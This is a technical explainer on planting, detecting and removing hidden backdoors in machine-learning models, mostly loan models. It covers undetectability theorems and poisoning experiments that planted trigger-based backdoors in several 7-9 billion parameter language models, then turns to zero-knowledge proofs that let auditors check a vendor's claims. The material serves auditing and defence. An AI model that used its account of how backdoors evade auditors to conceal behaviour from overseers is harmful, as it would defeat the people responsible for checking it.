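An auditor may want to know whether a model has a backdoor, find an input that triggers it, or remove it. The theorems have different implications for each goal, so "undetectable" does not mean that nothing can be done. The next table shows what the theorems do not rule out for an efficient auditor without the key, if their assumptions hold.

| Task | Black-box theorem | White-box theorems |
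|---|---|---|
| Detect the backdoor by queries | impossible | impossible |
| Detect it from the weights | may be possible | impossible |
| Find a small change that reverses a decision | no easier than in a clean model | no easier than in a clean model |
| Make new examples after seeing some | no easier than without them | possible after one |
| Remove the backdoor | not ruled out | not ruled out |

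Under the black-box theorem, an auditor may be able to tell from the weights that the vendor has added a backdoor, yet be unable to find an application that triggers it. A regulator in that position would have evidence of tampering but no wrong decision to show a court.

If an auditor finds that a tiny change to an application reverses the model's decision, the model may have a backdoor, or the changed application may be an ordinary adversarial example. A single reversal proves tampering only if clean models of that type don't have this weakness.

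The fourth row matters if one of the vendor's customers comes forward. With either kind of random network, an auditor who sees one application before and after the change can work out the key. She can then use it to reverse other refusals, which is strong evidence that someone planted the backdoor. With the black-box backdoor, even thousands of such pairs would not help her make a new one, though she could still confirm that each pair works.

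A bank can get rid of a backdoor it can't detect by discarding the model and training its own. Milder remedies are less certain to work. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a developer can convert any neural network into one that makes the same decisions but doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method. The new network has one extra layer and is only a few times larger. A bank that tried to train the backdoor away would notice that training had no effect, but it would still have the backdoor.

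"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" leaves open whether the white-box backdoors can survive further training of the whole network. With random Fourier features, retraining only the output layer is not enough to remove the backdoor, because the theorem holds for any efficient way of training that layer. A bank that bought such a model from a vendor would also have to replace the hidden weights with random numbers that the vendor had no part in choosing.

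## How far the undetectability theorems reach

The white-box theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues cover only networks with a single hidden layer of random weights that the developer never trains. They do not establish whether a developer could hide a backdoor equally well in the networks a regulator is more likely to encounter, which are deeper and have trained weights in every layer.

### Deeper networks and the choice of a clean model

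*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* describes work from 2024 that extended white-box hiding to a class of deeper networks and language models. That work relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two equally long programs that compute the same thing. The method is far too slow for practical use. The result also compares backdoored models with unusual clean models, which contain scrambled programs too. A regulator who found a large scrambled program inside a loan model could reject the model without knowing whether the program was harmful.

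Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) classifies their claim as one about eliciting the hidden behaviour, not detecting it. Without the key, even an auditor who has the weights can't efficiently trigger the behaviour, but she may still be able to detect that something is hidden in them.

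Work published in 2026 extends the theorems to trained image classifiers under different assumptions. The significance of such a result depends on which models count as clean.

### A backdoor that unlimited computing cannot reveal

In July 2026, Andrej Bogdanov, Alon Rosen and Neekon Vafa proved a theorem for networks with any number of layers, provided they meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a table of random numbers, which the developer draws from a normal distribution and never trains. It produces fewer numbers than it receives.
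- The remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences by more than a limited factor, so values that enter these layers far apart also leave them far apart.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as the brightness values from 0 to 255 in a digital photograph.

In the earlier loan example, the vendor's key makes a tiny change to an application and reverses the decision. Here, adding the key to an input moves every number in it up or down by 1, which is a large change but hardly affects the output.

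Suppose the first layer turns 10,000 numbers into 100. Randomly raising or lowering each of the 10,000 inputs typically changes each of the 100 results by about 100. Someone with the key can get that change down to as little as 2 × 10^(−28). Without the key, the best known efficient method gets it down to roughly 10, ignoring constants. If lattice problems are hard, no efficient method gets it far below 1 in large networks.

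Honest networks have such keys too. There are 2^10,000 possible patterns of ups and downs. If a pattern has a probability of 2^(−99) of leaving one of the 100 results almost unchanged, it has a probability of 2^(−9,900) of doing so for all of them. A random first layer therefore has about 2^100 keys on average. The main difference between a dishonest developer's network and an honest one is that somebody knows one of the dishonest network's keys.

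An auditor with unlimited time could search through every pattern and find keys, but she would find them in an honest network as well. To measure what else she could learn, Bogdanov and colleagues use the total variation distance between the two training procedures. If P₁(M) and P₀(M) are the probabilities that backdoored and honest training produce the model M, the distance is

½ Σ | P₁(M) − P₀(M) |,

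where the sum runs over all possible models (for continuous weights, it becomes an integral). This is also the largest advantage that any distinguisher can have, however long it runs.

The proof shows that the dishonest procedure favours first layers in proportion to how many keys they have. If all layers had the same number of keys, the two procedures would produce identical distributions. The number varies only slightly, so for a layer that turns n numbers into m, the distance between the distributions is on the order of √(m/n), apart from a logarithmic factor. With 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs, the inequalities in the proof limit any test's advantage to about 12 percentage points.

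That limit is above zero, and a simple test achieves part of it. The auditor adds up the squares of all the weights in the first layer. In the example, the total averages 1,000,000 for an honest layer and 999,900 for a backdoored one, but it typically varies by about 1,400 from layer to layer. If she flags every total below 999,950, she flags 51.4% of backdoored models and 48.6% of clean ones. If one vendor's models were either all clean or all backdoored, she could tell which with 95% confidence by testing about 2,200 of them. The 2022 definition of undetectability allows only a negligible advantage, so this backdoor is detectable. But an auditor with only one model learns very little, even with unlimited time.

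The condition on the later layers excludes most loan models. A model that outputs a single score must reduce the first layer's 100 results to one number, and no continuous function can do that while keeping all distant values apart. The key would also give its holder little advantage with such a model, since anyone who compares enough applications will find two very different ones with practically the same score. The theorem fits models that output long lists of numbers for comparing inputs, such as photo-matching systems. In a demonstration on pictures of clothing, the network placed an altered picture of an ankle boot much closer to the original than it placed a picture of a different ankle boot.

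### What the key is worth

A hidden key is dangerous only if it lets its holder do something others can't. Bogdanov and colleagues define a key's strength by comparing the best result an efficient outsider can get from the weights with the result the key guarantees. A strength above 1 means the key gives its holder an advantage. In their construction, the strength grows roughly as 2^(n/m).

They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing that the 2022 lattice version, which uses random Fourier features, has a strength below 1. An outsider who has the weights can efficiently find better adversarial examples than the key provides. The vendor in the loan example could therefore throw away its key, keep a copy of the weights, and go on selling altered applications.

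This criticism weakens the argument about robustness certificates for this type of network, but it doesn't make the backdoor detectable. If an efficient method finds small changes that reverse a backdoored network's decisions, it must work about as well on clean networks, because otherwise it could be used to distinguish them. The clean networks are therefore not robust either, and a certifier that rejects them all is correct. The criticism applies only to the lattice version. The objection to the other 2022 constructions is that Goldwasser and colleagues did not analyse how well an outsider could do without the key.

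A strong key can also be evidence against its holder. In the 2026 construction, anyone with the key can check it by comparing the model's output on the key with its output on an input of all zeros. If lattice problems are hard, nobody could have computed that key from the finished weights, so it must have come from whoever produced the first layer. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that honest developers could use such keys to prove that they trained a model. A regulator who received one from a whistleblower would have proof that the vendor had tampered with the layer.

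### When a class of models can be defended

A bank that can't tell whether its model has a backdoor could still try to recognise triggers as they arrive. Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu (2025) use a game to define when this is possible. The attacker chooses a model from some class and changes it to give a different answer on a trigger, which is drawn at random from the same population as ordinary inputs rather than chosen by the attacker. The changed model must also belong to the class and may differ from the original on only a tiny share of inputs. The defender receives a model and an input and has to say whether the input is a trigger. The class is efficiently defendable if an efficient defender usually succeeds.

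Kaneko reports that Christiano and colleagues proved that every efficiently learnable class of models is efficiently defendable. A class is efficiently learnable if some efficient procedure, given enough labelled examples from any model in the class, almost always returns a close approximation of that model.

Suppose the bank's model comes from a class that a learner can approximate to 99% accuracy from 10,000 examples, and the backdoor affects fewer than one ordinary application in a billion. The bank runs its model on 10,000 ordinary applications and trains a fresh model on the answers. The chance that any answer came from the backdoor is below 1 in 100,000, so the fresh model almost certainly learned only the clean behaviour. When an application contains the trigger, the two models give different answers about 99% of the time, and the bank can hold the application back.

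The original and fresh models also disagree on about 1% of ordinary applications. If ten of a million applicants used a trigger, the bank would hold back about 10,000 honest applications along with those ten. That may be acceptable if a loan officer can review them, but a disagreement is weak evidence against any one applicant. The defence also depends on the trigger being an ordinary application. If a vendor's key produces unusual applications, the fresh model might make the same mistake on them as the original.

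Scoring rules that add up points and compare the total with a threshold are efficiently learnable, so a bank that uses one has a defence of this kind. Christiano and colleagues used indistinguishability obfuscation to show that no efficient defence works for the class of all circuits of polynomial size, which can carry out any efficient computation. Neural networks in general also lack such a defence, because large enough ones can imitate these circuits. A regulator who wants a guaranteed defence therefore has to restrict which models an owner may use.

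### Backdoors planted through training labels

Learnability also limits an attacker who can plant a backdoor only by corrupting training data. The attacker wants the model to learn from examples a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If the rule worked like a digital signature, only the attacker could produce new triggers, but nobody could work out the rule from old ones, so the model couldn't learn it either.

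Kaneko proved in October 2026 that this can't happen when the rule affects training only through the labels. The proof requires the starting weights, settings and random numbers used in training to be independent of the rule, and the training inputs to come from the same population as the inputs on which the attacker will use the backdoor.

The proof has the auditor repeat the attacker's work. Suppose the attacker trained a model on 10,000 examples labelled "trigger" or "not a trigger". An auditor with 10,000 labelled examples of her own runs the same training procedure on them. Since the attacker's procedure reliably produces a model that follows the rule, hers does too, and she can use her model to classify any new input. If such a model misses a share ε₁ of triggers and reacts wrongly to a share ε₀ of other inputs, the share of inputs she misclassifies is

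ε₁ · P(trigger) + ε₀ · P(not a trigger).

With 10% of triggers missed, 5% of other inputs misread and equal numbers of each, she is wrong 7.5% of the time.

The auditor can therefore learn any rule that the attacker's training can learn from labels, using the same number of labels. The attacker can't avoid this by choosing a rule that no efficient procedure can learn, because training couldn't learn it either. Keeping a secret number inside the rule doesn't help, because the secret influences the weights only through the labels.

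### Experiments on four language models

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2). The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The attacker trained each model to give a fixed reply to triggers, and the defender trained a copy of the same original model to classify lists as triggers or non-triggers. Both used the same number of examples.

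Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. A hard rule multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added the products and divided the sum by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. Half of all lists were triggers under either rule, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the range across the four models after training with 10,000 triggers.

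| | Easy rule | Hard rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's model, on its training examples | 90% to 94% | 82% to 87% |
| Attacker's model, on new examples | 86% to 94% | 50% to 51% |
| Defender's model, on new examples | 85% to 93% | 48% to 51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models memorised most of their training examples but learned nothing that carried over to new lists. Lists of 16 numbers are too short for cryptographic hardness, so this result shows only that ordinary training fails to learn the rule, and another efficient method might still succeed.

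In another experiment, an input was a trigger only if it contained every string in a secret set of one to ten. Kaneko tried sample sizes from 30 to 10,000 and recorded the smallest at which each side reached 95% accuracy. The attacker's typical size was either the same as the defender's or the next size down. Three published poisoning methods, based on sentence structure, writing style and word choice, gave similar results. Attackers averaged 79% to 90% accuracy across the four models, and defenders averaged 80% to 88%.

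### What reconstruction leaves undone

An auditor who already has thousands of labelled triggers knows that the model has a backdoor. She would use reconstruction to find which other inputs set it off. Kaneko distinguishes reconstruction from detecting a backdoor, producing a single trigger or removing the behaviour, and proves nothing about those other tasks.

Triggers might come from an investigation after an incident, or from testers who set out to provoke bad behaviour. Kaneko also tried an existing tool that searches a model's weights for likely triggers. With one or two secret strings, its suggestions worked as well as true labels. With three to eight, the defender usually needed the next larger sample, and with ten, most runs failed. These results are encouraging, but the tool searched for text that would produce the attacker's fixed reply, so it needed that reply as input. The search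 would be harder for an auditor who doesn't know what a backdoor does.

The proof also assumes that the auditor knows the attacker's training procedure. A bank may know it if the bank trained the model itself on data that an outsider had corrupted. If a vendor trained the model, the bank would have to rely on the vendor's account of the procedure.

The larger problem is that a dishonest owner has no reason to tamper only with labels. An owner who trains the model also controls the random numbers and the weights, which Goldwasser and colleagues used. The positive result therefore protects a bank much better against outsiders who corrupt its data than against a vendor who builds its model.

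### The attack on structured lattices

Like the random Fourier theorem, the 2026 theorem assumes that problems on general lattices are hard. Anthropic's quantum attack works only on structured lattices, in which a fixed rule turns any step between grid points into other such steps. With four coordinates, for example, the rule can shift each number one place to the right and move the last to the front with its sign reversed, so if (3, 1, −2, 5) is a step, (−5, 3, 1, −2) is too.

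According to Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, the most practical earlier attacks on such lattices ignored this structure. The new attack exploits it, but gains an advantage only when the rule shifts an extremely long list of numbers. The hidden weights in the backdoored networks are random numbers with no such rule connecting them, so the attack has no structure to exploit.

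The attack's running time points the same way. CIRG gives it as

n^(poly(k) · log n),

where n is the length of the list that the rule shifts, k is the number of such lists that make up a step, and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. A lattice without structure has no long lists to shift, so it can grow only through k. Since k is in the exponent, the formula promises no useful saving there. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the release lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in structured lattices and raised its confidence in unstructured ones.

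Formulas of this kind are a poor guide to how much computation an attack would actually take. For n = 256, the length used in two current US standards, n^(log n) is 256^8, or 2^64, which sounds almost feasible. But CIRG estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of those standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The figures differ because n^(log n) leaves out k and the constants. The backdoor theorems have the same limitation. They guarantee that detection becomes infeasible as networks grow, but they don't specify how large a particular network must be for that to happen.

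*A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, September 2026) comes closer to the problems that matter here. It gives an algorithm for learning with errors, the task of telling slightly inaccurate linear equations in n secret numbers from pure noise. Cryptographers base the hardness of this task on general lattice problems. For certain ranges of error, Hu's algorithm solves the unstructured version in time 2^(Θ(n / ln ln n)). This is faster than exponential, because the exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, but still far from polynomial.

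If the first layer has only one output, the proof of the 2026 theorem needs a stronger assumption, that lattice problems resist even some algorithms that take more than polynomial time. In its usual form, the assumption is that solving these problems takes at least 2^(n^c) steps for some c above zero. Hu's algorithm takes longer than that for every c below 1, so it doesn't refute this assumption either.

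### Why the Exponential Time Hypothesis matters little here

3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every method for solving it needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, where c is a constant above zero. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow explains that OpenAI's algorithm solves it in about

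2^(O(n · log log n / √log n))

steps. The fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no constant c can work. But it shrinks very slowly. The next table compares running times for n = 1,000,000, setting all hidden constants to 1 and using logarithms to base 2 unless marked ln. The size n measures something different in each problem, so the table shows only how fast the formulas grow.

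| Formula | Example | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| n³ | a polynomial-time auditor | 2^60 |
| n^(log n) | simplest case of the structured-lattice attack | 2^397 |
| 2^(n / ln ln n) | Hu's algorithm | about 2^381,000 |
| 2^(n · log log n / √log n) | the new 3-SAT algorithm | about 2^967,000 |
| 2^n | trying every combination | 2^1,000,000 |

The backdoor theorems concern polynomial-time auditors, so overturning one through 3-SAT would require a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT, which would prove that P = NP. The new algorithm is far slower than polynomial time.

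The algorithm would probably not help an auditor who wrote "this pattern is a key for this network" as a 3-SAT problem, because the translation usually adds many variables. Suppose a problem with 1,000 unknown bits becomes a formula with a million variables. Trying all 2^1,000 combinations of the original bits would be far quicker than running the algorithm on the formula, which would take 2^967,000 steps. Fortnow gives the same reason why the algorithm brings nothing new for some well-known problems, such as finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total.

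Cryptographers have nevertheless found uses for the refutation. In *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, kjfriedo reports that researchers in Bochum published a subexponential method for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, which underlies many current encryption systems. That problem is one candidate for the one-way function in the black-box theorem, and a subexponential method doesn't rule it out.

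CIRG mentions similar attacks on structured lattices. Smart's *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (2026) presents one that ChatGPT derived at his prompting, and extends it to unstructured problems. The refutation is therefore relevant to the kind of lattice problem that protects the backdoors. But the running times are again far above polynomial, they depend on a theorem from other preprints, and the method would outperform existing ones only at astronomical problem sizes.

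The theorem for random ReLU networks assumes instead that planted clique is hard. According to Fortnow, the Exponential Time Hypothesis had implied that finding a group of k mutual acquaintances among n people takes about n^k steps in the worst case. That result has lost its support, though it may still be true, but the hypothesis was never known to imply that planted clique is hard. Computer scientists have also long known a method that solves planted clique in about n^(log n) steps, so this theorem never protected against auditors who can run many more steps than polynomial time allows.

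### What depends on each assumption

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues supported their assumptions partly by noting that neural networks had not compromised any standardised cryptographic system and that nobody expected them to. Within five months, the attack on structured lattices and the unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use had undermined that argument. The case for general lattices now rests on the failure of known attacks, including Anthropic's, to extend to them.

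The next table shows what each theorem would lose if someone found a polynomial-time method for the problem it assumes to be hard.

| Backdoor | Assumption | Consequence if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box, any model (2022) | some one-way function exists | queries might reveal the backdoor |
| Random Fourier features (2022) | general lattice problems are hard for quantum computers | the weights might reveal it |
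| Random ReLU network (2022) | planted clique is hard | the weights might reveal it |
| Deep network with a random first layer (2026) | general lattice problems are hard | it stays hidden, but outsiders might find keys too |

The 2026 backdoor would stay hidden because the limit on total variation is a fact about probabilities and does not assume that any problem is hard to compute. However, anyone could compute the backdoor's key, so holding it would no longer give an advantage, and a whistleblower's copy would no longer prove tampering.

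## Proving that the declared model produced the explanation

A dishonest owner can use cryptography to hide a backdoor, but a regulator can also use it to check an owner's claims. Suppose the regulator requires the bank to explain its refusals using LIME with fixed settings. The bank won't publish its model's weights, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs let the bank show that it followed the rule while keeping the weights secret.

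The bank publishes a commitment to its weights, which keeps them secret but prevents the bank from later claiming that it committed to different ones. With a zero-knowledge proof, the bank can then convince an outsider that a statement about the committed weights is true, such as "the model with these weights rejects this application", without revealing anything else about them. The bank can always produce a proof that passes the check if the statement is true, but has only a negligible chance of doing so if it is false.

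### From application to proof

*ExpProof* combines the two tools for LIME:

1. Before it answers anyone, the bank publishes commitments to its weights and to a secret random number. It also publishes the model's architecture, and either publishes LIME's settings or commits to them.
2. The applicant sends her application and a random number of her own.
3. The bank runs the model on her application. It uses the two random numbers to generate 300 altered copies, runs the model on those too, and fits a weighted sum to the results.
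4. The bank sends her the decision, the five features with the largest weights in the sum, and a proof.
5. She checks the proof against the published commitments.

The proof covers all 301 runs of the model, the way the bank generated the copies, and the choice of the five features. It also has to show that the weighted sum is the best fit, but the bank doesn't have to prove every step of its search for that sum. For this type of fit, a companion calculation gives a lower limit on the error of any sum. If the bank's sum has an error of 0.1203 and the limit is 0.1200, no other sum can improve on it by more than 0.0003. The proof only has to compare the two figures. The allowed difference between them is a public setting, and a large one would let the bank choose among several nearly best sums.

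### Keeping the samples honest

LIME's explanation depends on which altered copies of the input it draws at random. If the applicant's district appears among the top five features in 90% of runs, a bank that draws the copies itself could rerun LIME until the district drops off that list. With 44 runs, it would have a 99% chance of success.

ExpProof prevents this by adding the bank's number to the applicant's. Suppose only the last digit of the sum counts. If the bank has committed to 7 and the applicant sends 5, the result is 2. The bank fixed its number before it saw hers, and she chose hers without knowing the bank's, so neither could steer the result. Real systems use much longer numbers. A hash function then expands the sum into all the numbers needed for the copies. Its output looks random, but the same input always gives the same output.

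The bank could still pretend a request failed whenever it disliked the explanation, so an applicant who has to ask again should send the same random number.

### What an explanation costs to prove

The researchers tested ExpProof on US census data, German credit data and records of credit card customers. Their neural networks had two layers of 16 neurons, and their random forests had five or six trees. The table gives averages measured on a server with 64 processors. BorderLIME is a variant of LIME for applicants who are far from approval. The model may refuse every altered copy of such an applicant too, so LIME would have no change in decision to explain. BorderLIME searches outward from the applicant in several random directions until the decision changes, then runs LIME at the nearest point where it changed.

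| Model | Method | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | LIME | 1.2 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10 KB |
| Neural network | BorderLIME | 4.9 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18 KB |
| Random forest | LIME | 2.0 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16 KB |
| Random forest | BorderLIME | 8.5 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17 KB |

With a model this small, a bank that refused 1,000 people a day would need about 20 hours on one such server to prove LIME explanations for all of them.

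The researchers also measured fidelity on 1,000 new points near each of 50 people. They compared four versions of LIME, drawing the copies from a bell curve or evenly from a box, with or without extra weight for closer copies. All four had similar fidelity. Closeness mattered so little partly because, with the kernel width they used, even the furthest copy in the box gets a weight of exp(−0.04/0.5625), or about 0.93, compared with 1 for a copy identical to the applicant. BorderLIME was at least as faithful as LIME, and sometimes more so.

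Using 5,000 copies instead of 300 raised fidelity for every version, but the proof would then have to cover about 17 times as many runs of the model. High fidelity can also mean little, because if the model refuses almost everyone near the applicant, an explanation that always predicts refusal will match it almost perfectly.

### What the refused applicant learns

If the proof passes, the applicant knows that:

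- the committed weights refused the application she submitted;
- the same weights produced her explanation;
- the bank used the declared method and settings, on copies it did not choose;
- everyone whose proof refers to the same commitment dealt with the same weights.

To benefit from the last point, the customer has to get the commitment from a public register, because a bank that sent each customer a different commitment could use a different model for each.

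The proof does not make the explanation informative. In the earlier credit card example, LIME's kernel width determined whether an extra card seemed to help or hurt the applicant, and the bank could obtain a valid proof either way. A bank could also commit to the model that uses the branch instead of the district, refuse the same people, and prove that their district had no effect on the model's decision. *ExpProof* acknowledges that it can't protect against an owner who builds the model to produce harmless-looking explanations.

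Proving that the declared model produced an explanation doesn't show that the reference data are representative. A bank that used SHAP could commit to 1,000 reference records and prove that it had used them, even if they were nothing like its customers' records. LIME depends on data too, because it usually scales its changes to each feature by how much that feature varies in a dataset.

The bank can commit to the weights of a model with a backdoor, as it can with any other model. Every proof would still pass, including one for a secretly altered application that the model approves.

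### Checking that the certified model is in use

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to connect an audit with later decisions. The bank commits to a model, the auditor examines it and approves the commitment, and each customer receives a proof that the approved model made her decision. A bank that had switched models could not produce that proof. The customer only has to compare the proven decision with the one in her letter.

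Luck and colleagues also found that an owner can pass many published certification schemes with a model that behaves badly on new cases. To prevent this, the audit data must be independent of both the model and its training data. The bank should therefore commit to its model before the regulator chooses the test cases. The regulator can't safely reuse those cases once the bank has seen them, so each audit needs fresh data.

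Proving every decision while the customer waits may take too long. Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, replace these proofs with signed records and a later check:

1. The bank commits to a model and proves that its approval gap is below a limit on a dataset, which the bank may choose.
2. When a customer applies, she and the bank sign a record of the application and the decision. She sends the auditor a commitment to that record.
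3. Later, the bank proves to the auditor that the certified model made a random selection of those decisions, that the records are unchanged, and that the gap is also below the limit among real customers.

The bank gains little by choosing a convenient dataset in the first step, because the third step uses its actual customers. The second step adds about a quarter of a second per customer.

The number of decisions the auditor has to check hardly grows with the number of customers. Suppose she checks 7,600 at random, and the bank used another model for one customer in 1,000. The chance that she misses all of those customers is 0.999^7,600, or about 0.05%. If the bank did this for one customer in 10,000, the chance would be 47%. But even if all those customers belonged to a group that makes up 1% of the total, using the other model could change that group's approval rate by at most one percentage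 point.

The system depends on customers sending their commitments, and it assumes that the bank can't invent customers or collude with the auditor. In the version that Franzese and colleagues describe, the bank closes the gap by setting a separate approval threshold for each group. Two applicants who differ only in group can then get opposite decisions, so a model certified this way may fail a test for incoherent pairs.

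### Fairness proofs for larger models

The later check is still slow for large models. Franzese and colleagues report 9.7 seconds per customer for a network with 42.5 million parameters, which adds up to 112 days of computing for a million customers.

*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) avoids running the model on individual cases. It calculates an upper bound on the approval gap using only the committed weights and summary statistics about the two groups, such as the difference in average income. On a laptop, a proof for a network with 47 million parameters took 343 seconds to produce and 16 seconds to check, and it was about 1.2 GB.

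The calculation is fast, but its bound is very loose because it assumes the worst at each layer, and these assumptions compound. An approval gap can never exceed 1, yet every bound the researchers published for their trained models was above 1. They therefore propose using the bound as a score for comparing models with the same architecture. Within each dataset, fairer models did get lower scores, but the differences could be small. Two networks trained on the census data scored 57.0 and 54.8, although their real gaps were 9.5 points and 0.7 points. A regulator who saw only the scores would have little reason to prefer the second.

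Other proofs concern a decision about one person. FairProof, an earlier system, proves that a network treats similar people alike. Franzese and colleagues report that it took about four minutes per customer for a network with 130 parameters. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) proves a related property, robustness to changes in a single input up to a stated size. Its system, PANDA, took four to six minutes to produce a proof for image classifiers with 2.9 million parameters, and 10 to 14 seconds to check it.

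PANDA is faster partly because the owner searches outside the proof for suitable bounds on each neuron's output, then proves only that the bounds hold. The researchers tested a version without the masking that hides the weights, and they expect masking to increase the time by only a small constant factor. The proof covers a version of the model with rounded numbers, and the researchers checked the effect of rounding by experiment but did not prove a limit on it.

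A valid proof of this kind would also rule out a backdoor key that reverses that person's decision with a change smaller than the stated size, but the limits on robustness certificates apply here too.

### Proving how the owner trained the model

A zero-knowledge proof of training shows that the committed model came from running a declared algorithm on a committed dataset. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides one for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) provides one for neural networks.

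Proofs of training take much more computation than proofs of single decisions, because training repeats a larger calculation many times. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, put the proving time of Abbaszadeh and colleagues' method at about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take about 104 days.

Owners of language models can reduce the computation needed by proving only the last stage of training. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers LoRA fine-tuning, which adjusts a model by training a small set of added weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds of proving per step, depending on how many weights are added. That is 47 to 87 hours for 10,000 steps, although a laptop can check the combined proof in about 0.13 seconds. A proof of fine-tuning doesn't show how the original model was made, so that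 model could already have contained a backdoor.

Another way to reduce computation is to accept weaker evidence. In *Training Witnesses* (2026), the trainer's computer records hashes during training, and a verifier who knows the full starting state checks them. In Liang and colleagues' method, the owner commits to the finished model, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the owner proves how well the model does on them. This shows what the model can do on those texts, but not how the owner made it. The main operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

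A proof of training can also support audits long afterwards. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the owner proves once that the committed weights came from the committed data. Auditors can later ask for any calculation on those weights and data. For example, a regulator could ask how many of the bank's training records came from the complainant's district.

### Where the random numbers come from

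A proof that the vendor ran the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data can miss a backdoor if it doesn't cover how the random numbers used in training were chosen. In the white-box constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, the vendor tampers only with these numbers, so it can truthfully prove that it trained the model correctly with them. Goldwasser and colleagues give three ways to close this gap.

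**The verifier supplies the numbers.** The bank sends random numbers to the vendor, which proves that it used them. This prevents the vendor from hiding a key in the numbers, but whoever supplies them still could. That is no problem when a bank supplies the numbers for a model it is buying for its own use, but it would be if one contractor supplied them for every bank in the country.

**The owner proves that it sampled the random numbers properly.** The proof has to cover the process that produced the numbers, because no efficient test can tell tampered numbers from properly sampled ones. For example, the owner could show that it computed them with a hash function from a short starting number, called a seed. If the owner chose the seed, it would be very hard to find one that produced a hidden key, but the owner could train a model from each of 100 seeds and keep the one that suited it best.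 Someone else should therefore choose the seed, or at least contribute to it.

**Several parties generate the random numbers jointly.** Each party commits to a number, then they all reveal their numbers and add them up. The sum is random if at least one party chose its number at random. Without the commitments, the last party to reveal could pick a number that produces any sum it wanted. ExpProof uses a two-party version to draw LIME's copies.

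The proof takes the vendor considerably more computing than the training alone. Goldwasser and colleagues consider the need for an agreed training procedure a more serious limitation. The approach works when the bank specifies the procedure and the vendor only supplies computing power. If the bank hires the vendor for its expertise, the vendor also chooses the procedure, and a proof that it followed its own choices gives the bank much less assurance. Generating the random numbers honestly also doesn't protect against harmful examples in the training data.

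### What proofs cost for large models

The time needed to prove a language model's output has fallen quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured a proof time of 388 seconds for an earlier system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. In November 2026, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reported 92.5 seconds for a model with 32 billion parameters and a text of 4,096 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The proof used one graphics card and cost about 6.4 cents. Producing it still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

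Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak the weights, so the system suits models whose weights are already public. He also describes Anthropic's FlashProve, which hides the weights and works on a model with 400 billion parameters. By default, each of its proofs covers only one token of the output.

An explanation costs far more than an answer because it requires many runs of the model. If the bank used a 32-billion-parameter model and each altered copy needed a full 4,096-token run, the 301 runs behind one LIME explanation would cost about $19 and take nearly eight hours on one card. Shorter applications would cost less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* offers an alternative that takes milliseconds, but it opens only selected paths through the calculation and reveals the weights along them.

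The bank would also have to change the model it uses. These proofs work with whole numbers, while language models normally use decimals and round them slightly differently on different machines. Solberg's whole-number version chose the same next token as the original in 86.3% of positions. A proof about that version helps a customer only if the bank also uses that version to decide her application.

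### Who has to take part

An auditor can send test applications without the bank's help, but only the bank can prove something about its secret weights. Honest banks might volunteer proofs, since a proof protects their weights better than an inspection does. A dishonest bank would decline, so a regulator would have to make the proofs compulsory. The regulator would also have to prescribe the method, keep the register of commitments and give customers software for checking proofs.

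ExpProof and PANDA use commitments based on elliptic curves, and researchers have recently found faster attacks, at least in theory, on the mathematical problem that keeps these commitments secure. A bank that could solve that problem could make an old commitment fit new weights. Sable's commitments rely on hash functions instead, which those attacks do not affect.

A regulator who can demand the model's weights needs much less of this, and she can look for problems that nobody thought to write into a proof. She would still want a public commitment to the weights, along with proofs or spot checks of real decisions, to check that the bank uses those weights for its customers.

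## Removing hidden behaviour without finding it

A bank that can't tell whether its vendor's loan model contains a backdoor can train its own model, or make the vendor prove how it trained the one it sold. If both are too expensive, the bank can keep the model but stop relying on its direct answers. For each application, it runs the model on other inputs and works out a decision from the results. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. They credit the analogy to Or Zamir.

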